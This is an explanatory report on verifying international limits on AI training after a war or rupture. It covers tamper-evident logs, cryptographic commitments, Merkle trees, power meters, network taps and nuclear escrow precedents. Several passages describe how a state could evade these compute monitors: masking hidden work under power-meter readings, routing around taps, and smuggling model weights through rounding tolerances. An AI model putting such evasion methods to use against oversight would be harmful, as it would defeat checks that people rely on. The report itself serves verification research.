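# Tamper-evident logs and escrowed records for delayed verification of AI development

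## What is delayed verification, and when would states need it?

Delayed verification means checking, after a war or a breakdown in relations, whether a state kept to an agreement that limits its development of artificial intelligence (AI). During development, the state records how it uses its AI chips, datasets and models, and stores the records so that any later change can be detected. Inspectors who lost access to the state's data centres examine the records when they return.

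No such scheme is in operation, and there is no agreement yet for one to verify. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed on a channel for handling incidents that involve AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later, their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of major military uses of AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither account mentions a limit on training.

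### Training runs and limits on them

The usual target of such a limit is frontier AI, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Companies train these models starting from a very large set of numbers, called weights. Chips pass batches of data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Thousands of chips share the work and exchange results over fast links. The training code determines the order of the data and the size of each adjustment. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that the company does not lose the whole training run if hardware fails.

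Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these ingredients to limit. Anyone can copy data and code in minutes, but chips are physical objects that few firms can make, and engineers can count the operations they perform. Proposals therefore tend to cap the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a cap, between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Scher, Abecassis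 and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

An agreement could also require safety tests, or restrict models built for military purposes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that much of the checking would be the same whatever the rule, because inspectors have to find out which models, data and code the other side used.

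### Why a break ends ordinary verification

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state, together with its companies, whose AI development is under scrutiny. The verifier is the state or international body that checks the prover's claims. In a treaty between rivals, each state is both prover and verifier. In this report, a "break" is a period of war or rupture in which the verifier has no access to the prover's sites.

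Until then, the verifier can inspect sites in person. Physical inspection is the most straightforward method and has the strongest precedent, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared rely on on-site inspectors. Such inspections can be very intrusive. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. The arrangement lasted thirteen years, according to AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, and both arrangements depended on the host country's permission.

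*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides methods into three groups: "national technical means", such as satellites, which need no permission from the suspected state; methods that require that state's approval; and methods that require rules about hardware. If cooperation between states breaks down, they immediately lose the methods that need approval. The hardware methods probably become weaker too, because someone has to check the devices for tampering.

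Without each other's cooperation, states can observe mostly buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts, enough to need cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. But the images show only the exterior, and the chips inside could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computations on their own, and that both sides must actively participate in checking compliance with rules about computation.

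A break in verification can happen without a war. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty that gave the United States and Russia a formal way to monitor each other's nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight, according to another issue of AMC Insights (2026). The problem can also begin before inspectors leave. The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification, as the defence journal War on the Rocks notes. A state that expects to lose access during a crisis may refuse to limit its AI development because it would otherwise be unable to learn whether its rival had used the crisis to race ahead. Delayed verification would give it an answer only after the break, but might make the rival more careful in the meantime.

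### A running example

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train any model with more than 10^26 operations. One of them has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each about as powerful as an H100. Relations collapse, and the other state's inspectors leave and return 18 months later.

The cluster is large but no longer exceptional. The research group Epoch AI lists a site of that size as the world's largest in September 2024, but by May 2026 the largest had about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The limit would constrain real projects, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run in its data, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

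The returning inspectors would have to account for every month of the 18-month break, because a single unexplained month is long enough for a complete violation. This follows from a rough calculation. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak rate at the 16-bit precision common in training, the whole cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It then reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so the break has room for nearly nineteen such runs.

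The stakes grow with the length of the break. Compute for frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace it would rise about elevenfold in 18 months. After such a break, a state that had kept to the limit would have good reason to wonder whether the other state had done the same.

### Correctness and completeness

When the inspectors return, they receive a declaration that lists, say, three training runs of 3 × 10^25 operations each. Each run would have occupied the cluster for about nine days. The declaration is correct if everything in it is true, meaning that the three runs took place with the data, code and number of operations it gives. It is complete if the prover left nothing out, such as a fourth run.

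A declaration can be correct in everything it states and still conceal a violation by omitting a run. Correctness is easier to check than completeness, because inspectors could repeat part of a declared run and compare the results, but they cannot do this for a run they don't know about.

One way around this is to make the prover account for all of the cluster's time. If it also has to explain the other 520 or so days, it can hide a fourth run only by making a false claim about some of them, such as that the chips were serving customers. Inspectors can then test that claim. Baker and colleagues build their framework on this kind of compute accounting.

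Delayed verification works only for chips that the verifier knows about, because even flawless records from a declared cluster are no evidence about an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues therefore divide completeness into two questions: whether a known cluster did undeclared work, and whether the prover has undeclared clusters. The second is a serious concern here because, on the assumptions above, about 5,300 chips running for the whole 18 months would pass 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Their figure rests on a single open analysis, and they cannot rule out larger sites that a state deliberately conceals.

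### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The basic tool for fixing the contents of a record works like a sealed envelope. Anna wants to prove after an election that she predicted the winner, without revealing her prediction beforehand. She writes a name on a slip of paper, seals it in an envelope and gives the envelope to a friend. The friend cannot read the name, and Anna can no longer change it. After the election, they open the envelope together.

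A commitment does the same with data. It is a short value that binds its author to the data without revealing them. Commitments usually use a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and no one can feasibly find two files that share a hash. If Anna published the hash of her prediction alone, her friend could hash the name of every candidate and see which result matched. She therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, publishes the hash, and keeps the number secret. To open the commitment, she reveals the name and the number, and her friend computes the hash again and checks that it matches the published one.

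A state could keep a checkpoint of several terabytes at home and deposit only its hash, a few dozen characters long, abroad. With a Merkle tree, a structure in which hashes are computed from other hashes, a single hash can cover millions of files.

A digital signature shows who produced a hash, which the hash alone does not. The signer uses a private key that no one else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed since it was signed. If the prover signs its hashes, it cannot disown them later. A recording device could also sign them, though its signatures are reliable only if nobody has extracted its key. MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms warns that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key and using it to forge reports.

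Software that applies these tools to training already exists on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that hashes and signs the records of a training job as it runs. An outsider can then detect tampering by comparing the finished model and its dataset with the stored hashes. The prototype handles modest classification and regression tasks, which are much smaller than training a frontier model.

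None of this guarantees that a record is true. Anna could also cheat without tampering with an envelope, by leaving a different name with each of several friends and asking only one of them to open their envelope. Similarly, a prover could commit to the records of its lawful runs and keep no records of an unlawful one.

### What delayed verification needs

For the inspectors in the example to learn anything, someone must capture the evidence at the time, make it impossible to alter, preserve it through the break, and open it afterwards for someone who can judge it.

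Capture has to start, or at least the equipment has to be in place, before relations break down, because no state will let an enemy's engineers install devices during a war. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) comes closest to a design for this purpose. It proposes putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to hash all the traffic, at sites of 100,000 chips and more. The verifier would receive only the hashes and could later challenge the prover to produce the data behind any of them.

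A prover that holds both the records and the only copy of their hashes can replace both, so preventing undetected changes requires keeping a copy of the hashes outside the prover's control. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the verifier receives each hash almost immediately and notes the time. If a war cut off communication between the prover and the verifier, another party would have to receive the hashes.

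The original data must also be preserved, because no one can rebuild a file from its hash. Cankaya and colleagues leave the prover to store that data for as long as the agreement requires. During an 18-month war, a missile could destroy the archive, or the prover could burn it and claim the fire was an accident. The surviving hash would show that some file had existed but reveal very little about its contents.

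To open and check the escrowed records, the judges need a key and chips on which to repeat parts of the training. The prover will want assurance that they cannot take its weights, so Cankaya and colleagues assume the work happens in a separate, secure facility. The prover must also consent to the opening, and it may refuse. Iran, for example, kept recordings from nuclear inspectors' cameras under seal and withheld them.

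### Designs for peacetime

Nearly all of this literature assumes that an agreement is already operating. Baker and colleagues describe a verifier that runs its checks periodically. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Even Cankaya and colleagues, whose method delays examining the data, assume that someone is monitoring the site to ensure that no traffic bypasses their devices. Once the monitors have gone, the prover could lay another cable or carry a model out on a drive.

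In war, inspectors also lose the ability to infer cheating from a state's refusal to cooperate, which they depend on in peacetime. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But a state at war will expel its enemy's inspectors whether or not it is cheating, so its refusal proves very little.

The peacetime designs are themselves unfinished. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, finds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification devices built into AI hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

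The case for using such records across a war is therefore largely inferred from these designs and from nuclear precedents, such as inspectors' seals and proposals for the deferred verification of fissile material. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because plutonium hidden during a war still physically exists when inspectors return, whereas a state can erase the logs of a training run in seconds and keep the model.

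## What should be recorded, and which devices could record it?

To check the three declared runs in the running example, inspectors need a description of each run and independent evidence of what the chips did. The description is the training transcript (the data, code, settings, random seeds and checkpoints), which only the prover can supply. The independent evidence must cover the whole break and come from a source the prover cannot easily rewrite. Researchers have proposed capturing it on the chips, at the power supply and on the cables. Inspectors would compare this evidence with the operator's own account, which is a cheaper record.

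### The operator's registry

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that each data centre keep a registry of what its chips do, as the basis for compute accounting. In the example, the cluster has about 1.3 billion chip-hours during the break, and a forbidden 29-day run would need about 5 per cent of them. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account convincingly for about 95 per cent of the chip-hours.

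A registry consists only of claims, so it needs no new technology and nobody has to trust it. It is useful because it commits the prover to one detailed account that verifiers can check against other records. Cankaya's 2026 working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses a "manifest" for this purpose, in which the operator states which recorded traffic belongs to which job. The verifier might receive only broad labels, such as "file download", while the prover keeps a detailed version private until a check requires it.

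### Logs on the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips keep their own logs. Each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would periodically save a snapshot of whatever part of a model's weights was in the chip's memory. Security features in the hardware would attest that the approved firmware was running. An inspector would later read the logs of a random sample of chips. For the hash of each snapshot, the prover would have to provide a matching training transcript, and the two sides would check that retraining from the transcript produces the same weights.

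The sample can be small. If the prover used a tenth of the example's cluster for a forbidden run, which would take about 290 days, a random sample of 50 chips would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one chip used in the run. The method also works if verification is interrupted, because the log can stay on the chip until someone reads it.

The chip is the weak point, because the verifier has to trust it even though the prover owns it and may have helped make it. Baker and colleagues concluded that on-chip methods give the most direct view of a computation but face the most severe security problems. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Shavit acknowledged that companies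 had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary features. Attaching a secure processor to each existing chip could make replacement unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

### Power meters and other sensors

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power feed can limit how much work a prover can hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how tight that limit is. The limit is weaker because the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 chip, it ranged from 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to require a lot of energy. A prover can run its declared work on numbers that require little energy and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

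Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter readings cannot exclude. It is a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. Both energy and time limit the hidden work, and the smaller limit applies:

β(h) = min [ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work occupies, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's background power draw, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one.

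For declared work in a 16-bit format and hidden work in 8-bit integers, the three energies are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed in the declared format if it did nothing else. A real cheater may not be able to reach that bound, but in a test attack Kimpson and colleagues hid work amounting to 41% of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than an honest run.

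The bound falls to 0.34 if inspectors re-run the declared work on their own chips, but they would also need to know the clock speed at which the prover ran it, and no method of observing that speed is ready for use. The bound falls to 0.059 if inspectors also assume that the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model components in the experiment, and that the chip was never cold. Even that bound is too loose for a long break. In 18 months, the example's 100,000 chips could perform 4.7 × 10^27 operations at a peak of about 10^15 operations per second each, and 0.059 of that total is 2.8 × 10^26, nearly three times the limit. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from single A100s and nobody has extended the bound to a whole facility.

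Meters are better at showing whether chips were running at all. Baker and colleagues think that counting active chip-hours needs little further research, and a few standard electricity meters can cover a whole site. A verifier could use such a log to challenge a claim that most of a cluster was switched off for a month. The verifier has to trust the meter, and inspectors have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Antennas, microphones and thermal cameras might add detail. An antenna beside the rack might reveal the missing clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues leave that to future work.

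### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. The technology is mature in other industries. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 taps to capture its trading traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* compares three places to install taps in an AI data centre.

| Position of the tap | Traffic it captures | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's |
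|---|---|---|
| At the edge, on links to the outside world | Users' requests, the model's answers, remote commands, files entering or leaving | about 0.01% or less |
| On links between chips and storage | Datasets and weights that the chips load, checkpoints that they save | 0.3–0.5% |
| On links between chips | Intermediate results that the chips exchange | 0.2–1.5% |

The parts for the edge would cost an estimated $885,000, for about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. That would cover a site of 200,000 AI chips even if its traffic were a hundred times what Cankaya expects. For comparison, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion.

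Edge taps mainly reveal how customers use a model. A training run can leave few traces there, since the data go in and the finished model comes out weeks later or stays inside. Taps on the storage links look more useful for enforcing a limit on training, because a large run can hardly proceed without saving checkpoints. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, hardware and other faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour. Without checkpoints, a cheater would lose the run's progress at each failure, but they might avoid the tapped links by saving checkpoints on drives inside the servers.

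Links between chips carry data directly from the computation, but far too much to store, so Cankaya proposes recording random samples. Some of these links are also hard to tap. Over short distances, chips often communicate through copper wires, which have no equivalent of the simple splitters available for optical fibre. Google's largest groups contain more than 9,000 chips, enough to complete a frontier training run within one group, in which case a tap placed between groups would record none of it.

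The most detailed tap design is Cankaya and colleagues' system for hashing all traffic at the edge, built around what they call the Secure Gateway Device. It works in six steps:

1. A packet of data arrives at the data centre, where a gateway decrypts it and passes it to the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of the packet's header in which someone could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message either.
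3. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of a group of packets.
4. The hash leaves through an optical fibre. A splitter, made by fusing strands of glass together, sends the same light to the prover and the verifier, and each notes the time of arrival.
5. The prover computes the hash again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the verifier received nothing else. It keeps this copy and a list of the requests and answers that each hash covers.
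6. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check them against the hashes and re-run the work that produced them.

The second step needs random numbers to fill the header fields, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before learning the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, so neither controls the result.

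In this design, each side trusts its own processors and does not have to trust the other's. If the verifier's processor sent out secrets along with the hashes, the prover would find bits that did not match its own calculation. The prover can also re-send the hashes through its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the light or its timing. If that equipment altered a hash, the verifier would detect the change through a second splitter on the outgoing fibre. The only parts that both sides must trust are pieces of glass with no circuits, which they can examine under a microscope.

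Nobody knows how to provide a single chip that both sides would trust, although that would be simpler. In the system overview, Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of its chemical impurities, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

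The design in the system overview keeps the taps as simple as possible and moves all complex work to a separate set of at least three computers inside the prover's data centre. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust one of these computers, and no result leaves unless the computers agree. Separating capture from evaluation is especially useful for delayed verification because inspectors can test old records with new software, so a cheater would have to defeat tests that did not exist when it cheated.

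The parts of such a system exist, but no one has built a complete one. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their device in software, and they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar system that records commitments to encrypted traffic, and its prototype is still being planned.

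Both designs have to deal with messages hidden in a model's answers. Because of rounding differences between chips, a re-run does not always reproduce an answer exactly, so inspectors allow some tolerance, which a prover could use to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

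### How much the prover would have to store

Cankaya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the stored data for a site of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, with every token in its own 200-byte packet. In a year, the verifier would receive 200 petabytes (PB) of hashes, and the prover would store 1,260 PB of traffic on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. An 18-month break would raise the prover's total to about 1,900 PB and €34 million. The real figures should be much lower. For instance, hashing packets in groups of a hundred would cut the hashes sent to the verifier to 2 PB a year.

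Baker and colleagues found that storing usage data for a month adds on the order of 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing them with a large model. On their figures, 18 months of storage would add roughly 0.3 per cent. Privacy is a harder problem than cost. Some AI companies let customers choose to have no data retained. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting records after perhaps a few days as one safeguard, but delayed verification rules that out. They also suggest that the verifier pick a small random sample from the hashes, without seeing the contents, and that the prover store only the data in that sample. This would still work with delayed verification.

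A checkpoint of the weights of a model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. Suppose training takes a million steps of five seconds each, or about 58 days. Keeping a checkpoint from every step would require 810 petabytes, or nearly 29,000 of the hard drives in the estimate above, at a cost of €14.5 million. Keeping one every thousand steps, or about every 83 minutes, would require 810 terabytes, or 29 drives.

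Resuming training exactly requires the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. The optimizer, the part of the training code that sets the size of each adjustment, commonly keeps two of these averages for every weight. At four bytes each, they add 3.2 terabytes, bringing a full snapshot to about 4 terabytes. Saving one step in a thousand would then fill about 145 drives, still a trivial expense. Saving every step would mean writing about 800 gigabytes a second for two months.

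As a compromise, the prover could hash the weights at every training step but store the full weights at only one step in a thousand. To produce the weights behind a hash from between two of these snapshots, the prover would have to retrain from the earlier snapshot and reproduce the weights exactly, because even a rounding difference changes the hash.

### Leaving recorders unattended during a break

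These designs assume extensive site monitoring. In Cankaya's system overview, it continuously covers who enters, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and the outer perimeter. Sensors check the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors occasionally examine a sample of the seals, splitters and sensors. Cankaya considers physical monitoring unavoidable because no one can yet build hardware that is sure to reveal tampering by a capable state. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that access to sites can often substitute for technology that is not ready, but this substitute is unavailable during a break in access.

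Power meters would be the easiest devices to leave behind. One eight-byte reading per second for 18 months takes up less than 400 megabytes, and the meter needs no outside connection. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already read some device logs on site under the owner's supervision. But the prover could bypass the meter with a second power cable, so the log would show only the minimum energy the site could have used.

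On-chip logs could also run without a link or any extra equipment. But during a break, the prover would have 18 months to practise defeating the security features on 100,000 chips, with no risk of a surprise inspection. It could also claim that an air raid had destroyed the most incriminating chips.

If hashes could no longer leave the country, network taps would have to store them. Cankaya notes in the feasibility study that this requires a storage device that both sides trust and a retrieval that both can watch. Storage space would not be an obstacle, since the hashes for the whole break would fit into 1.5 gigabytes if each covered one second of traffic. But covering a full second with each hash would make challenges larger, because the prover might have to produce 40 gigabytes of traffic to open one hash.

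Reliability is a greater concern, because the Secure Gateway Device sits in the path of the traffic and the data centre could lose its connection if the device failed. With the verifier's engineers shut out, even an honest prover would have little choice but to route its traffic around the broken device. A passive splitter on a fibre does not interrupt traffic when the recorder behind it fails, but it does less to stop data being smuggled out, because it leaves messages hidden in headers and timing untouched. For any kind of tap, Cankaya lists secure installation and power supply as unsolved problems.

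Restricting the cluster's network might be more durable than recording its traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Such a group can answer text queries efficiently but cannot efficiently join others in a large training run. This approach also assumes physical monitoring, and a prover could rewire the groups during a break in that monitoring. But rewiring a cluster of 100,000 chips would be a much bigger job than laying one cable around a tap, and might be harder to undo before the inspectors returned.

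Once the prover alone controls the building, the recorders provide stronger evidence of cheating than of compliance. A power log showing heavy use during a month when the chips were supposedly off, or a storage tap holding hashes that the prover cannot explain, is strong evidence because the prover had no reason to plant it. A clean record is much weaker evidence because the prover might have bypassed the recorders. Cankaya points out that a cheater who switched off the monitors would leave conspicuous gaps in the stream of hashes, but power cuts and bombing would also cause gaps during a war.

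Using several kinds of recorder would make a clean record more credible. To hide a 29-day run, the prover would have to keep its checkpoints off the tapped storage links, explain the electricity it used, falsify the chips' logs and write a registry that matched all of them. This would involve more people, and one mistake could expose the run. But the same state would have access to every device for 18 months, so the safeguards could all fail together. Before relying on the records, returning inspectors would have to take apart a sample of the recorders and search the site for new cables.

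## How can a state commit to its records without revealing them?

The records described so far would show an enemy where the prover's chips are and what they are doing, so the prover will want to keep the records secret at least until the break ends. The verifier needs the records fixed long before then. A commitment prevents the prover from changing the records undetected, without revealing them. If the commitment is suitably structured, the prover can reveal one record while keeping the rest secret.

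### The commitment formula

To commit to a record m, the prover picks a random number r and hands over

C = H(r, m)

where H is a hash function. Anna's sealed election prediction had this form, with the candidate's name as m, and revealing r and m opens the commitment. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, define the two properties that C must have. It is hiding if nobody can work out m from it, and binding if the prover cannot later open it to a different record.

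Both properties depend on how long guessing takes. With a hash of n bits, an attacker needs about 2^n attempts to find an input that produces a given hash, and about 2^(n/2) to find two inputs that share one, according to *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019). Modern hashes usually have at least 256 bits. Breaking the binding of a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 attempts, which would take the running example's cluster of 100,000 chips about 270 billion years even if each attempt were a single operation.

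The estimate for hiding assumes that the input is hard to guess. But an entry in a cluster's registry may have only five possible values: "off", "customers" or one of three declared training runs. Without r, the verifier could try all five, as Anna's friend could have tried every candidate. If r is a random 256-bit number, the verifier would have to try up to 2^256 values of r for each of the five. Every record needs its own r, because opening a record reveals its r and would expose any other record with the same r.

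Storing billions of random numbers is awkward, so Perry and Zhukov compute them from a single secret key and each record's position. The prover then has to guard only the key. But anyone who stole the key could guess the contents of the whole registry, and a prover that lost it could no longer open any of its commitments.

### A Merkle tree by hand

A state that committed to each record separately would have to send billions of hashes. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. Suppose a dataset has four documents, and the commitments to them are 12, 45, 78 and 34. A toy hash function combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits.

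- Documents 1 and 2: 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which gives 51.
- Documents 3 and 4: 3 × 78 + 7 × 34 = 472, which gives 72.
- The root: 3 × 51 + 7 × 72 = 657, which gives 57.

The prover hands over only the root, 57. To prove later that document 3 was in the dataset, it reveals the document and its random number, and the verifier computes 78 from them. The prover also supplies 34 and 51. The verifier combines 78 with 34 to get 72, then 51 with 72 to get 57, which matches the root. If the prover had altered the document so that its commitment became 79, the calculation would end at 78 instead of 57. A two-digit hash offers no security, since anyone can find other inputs that lead to 57, but the procedure is the same with a 256-bit hash.

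Proving that one document belongs to a set of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the set adds one more. For 2^30 documents, or about a billion, the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The verifier stores only the 32-byte root. The whole tree takes up about 69 gigabytes, which the prover can store or recompute.

A proof of this kind reveals nothing about the other documents, as *Trust but Verify* (2021) notes in applying Merkle trees to mobility data. This secrecy depends on the random numbers, because the proof for document 3 gave the verifier the commitment to document 4. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts a commitment with its own random number at each leaf, instead of a plain hash. The formal definition in *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, includes one label in the hash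 of every leaf and a different label in every hash higher up, so that a prover cannot pass off a pair of inner hashes as a document.

Committing to records takes little computation. Meiklejohn and colleagues committed to 100 million entries in 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single entry took tens of microseconds. Large files take longer to hash. On one machine with 128 virtual processors, the 2.3 terabytes of files for the model Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes. At that speed, a full 4-terabyte snapshot from the storage example would take about 57 minutes, so one machine could keep up with a prover that saves a snapshot every 83 minutes. Hashing the 810 gigabytes of weights at every five-second step would require about 140 such machines.

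### One root for a training run

The prover should not be able to mix parts of different runs after the fact. It can therefore build a separate tree for each part of the run and use the roots of these trees as the leaves of a small tree on top:

- the dataset, with one leaf per document
- the code, settings and random seeds
- the initial weights
- the checkpoints, in order
- the compute log, with one leaf per period of chip time

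The top tree adds three levels, so proving that a document belonged to this particular run takes 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes.

A shared root stops the prover from swapping a part later, but the prover could still have assembled parts that never belonged together. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make some of these mismatches detectable by deriving the random seed from the data:

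s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses, so that it can train on the same data more than once. The seed s determines the initial weights and the order of the whole dataset, so changing one bit of one document changes both. A verifier who has only the hashes of the documents can recompute s and check that the declared initial weights follow from it. The method requires the data to exist before training starts, so it does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data as it learns.

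The timing of the commitments also matters, because a prover that committed to everything at the end of a run could invent a dataset to suit the final weights. Shavit suggests that the prover commit to the data and settings at the start, and that the chips log the hash of this commitment. At that point the prover cannot know which weights the training will produce or when a chip will record them.

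### Chaining one period to the next

Philippe and colleagues extend the same idea to declarations that a state renews at regular intervals. The state signs each new commitment, and the signature also covers a hash of the signed commitment from the period before. Leaving out the signatures, the commitment for period t is

C_t = H(C_{t−1}, R_t)

where R_t is the root of that period's records. Changing a record from day 100 changes the root for that day, and therefore every later value in the chain.

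This is especially useful in a break, because one late value commits the prover to all the earlier records. If the prover commits daily and the value for day 300 is the last to reach a third country before communications fail, that 32-byte value binds the prover to its records for all 300 days. It does not cover later records, and the chain does not bind the prover at all unless at least one value has left its control. The links also show only the order of the records, so dating them requires further evidence.

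### The escrow for North Korea

Arms controllers have considered such commitments for decades. According to Perry and Zhukov, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed them in 1990 for declaring conventional forces in Europe. The use closest to delayed verification is in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), which proposes that nuclear states commit to the current contents of their arsenals before any treaty requires it, so that a state could later demonstrate the history of a particular warhead.

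Two years later, Philippe and colleagues worked out the most detailed design, for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete declaration of sites and weapons at the outset, but North Korea would have been handing over a list of targets that the United States could use if the talks collapsed. With the escrow, North Korean diplomats could instead bring a single hash, which would commit them to the full declaration without revealing any of it.

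Philippe and colleagues assign each point on a map grid a place in the tree. The grid covers the country from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with one point per minute of latitude and longitude. It has 7 × 6 × 60², or 151,200, points, spaced a little over a mile apart from north to south and a little under a mile from east to west. They write each point's two coordinates as binary numbers and join them into an 18-bit key. The point (420, 360), for example, has the key 110100100101101000. Each bit of the key gives a left or right turn on the way down from the root to the point's place in the tree.

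Every point has its own leaf. Philippe and colleagues expected 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the leaves would contain a commitment to the statement that nothing is there. To an outsider, these leaves look the same as one that describes a missile base.

A leaf with a site in it has two layers. The outer message contains:

1. a random number from North Korea
2. a random number from the inspectors
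3. the type of facility, its coordinates and its status
4. the hash of the inner message

The inner message lists the site's warheads and missiles, and the quantities and isotopes of its uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer message to show what a site is, and keep the inner one sealed until shortly before an inspection. The inner message needs its own random number because a small count of warheads is easy to guess. The inspectors' number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number.

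Inspectors would then visit the opened sites and compare what they found with the declaration. Each match would make the entries still sealed more believable, especially if the inspectors chose the sites at random. North Korea might, however, insist on starting with the sites that were already known or least sensitive. It would also have to agree not to move weapons between sites, and satellites would watch for movements, because otherwise a correct declaration would soon be out of date.

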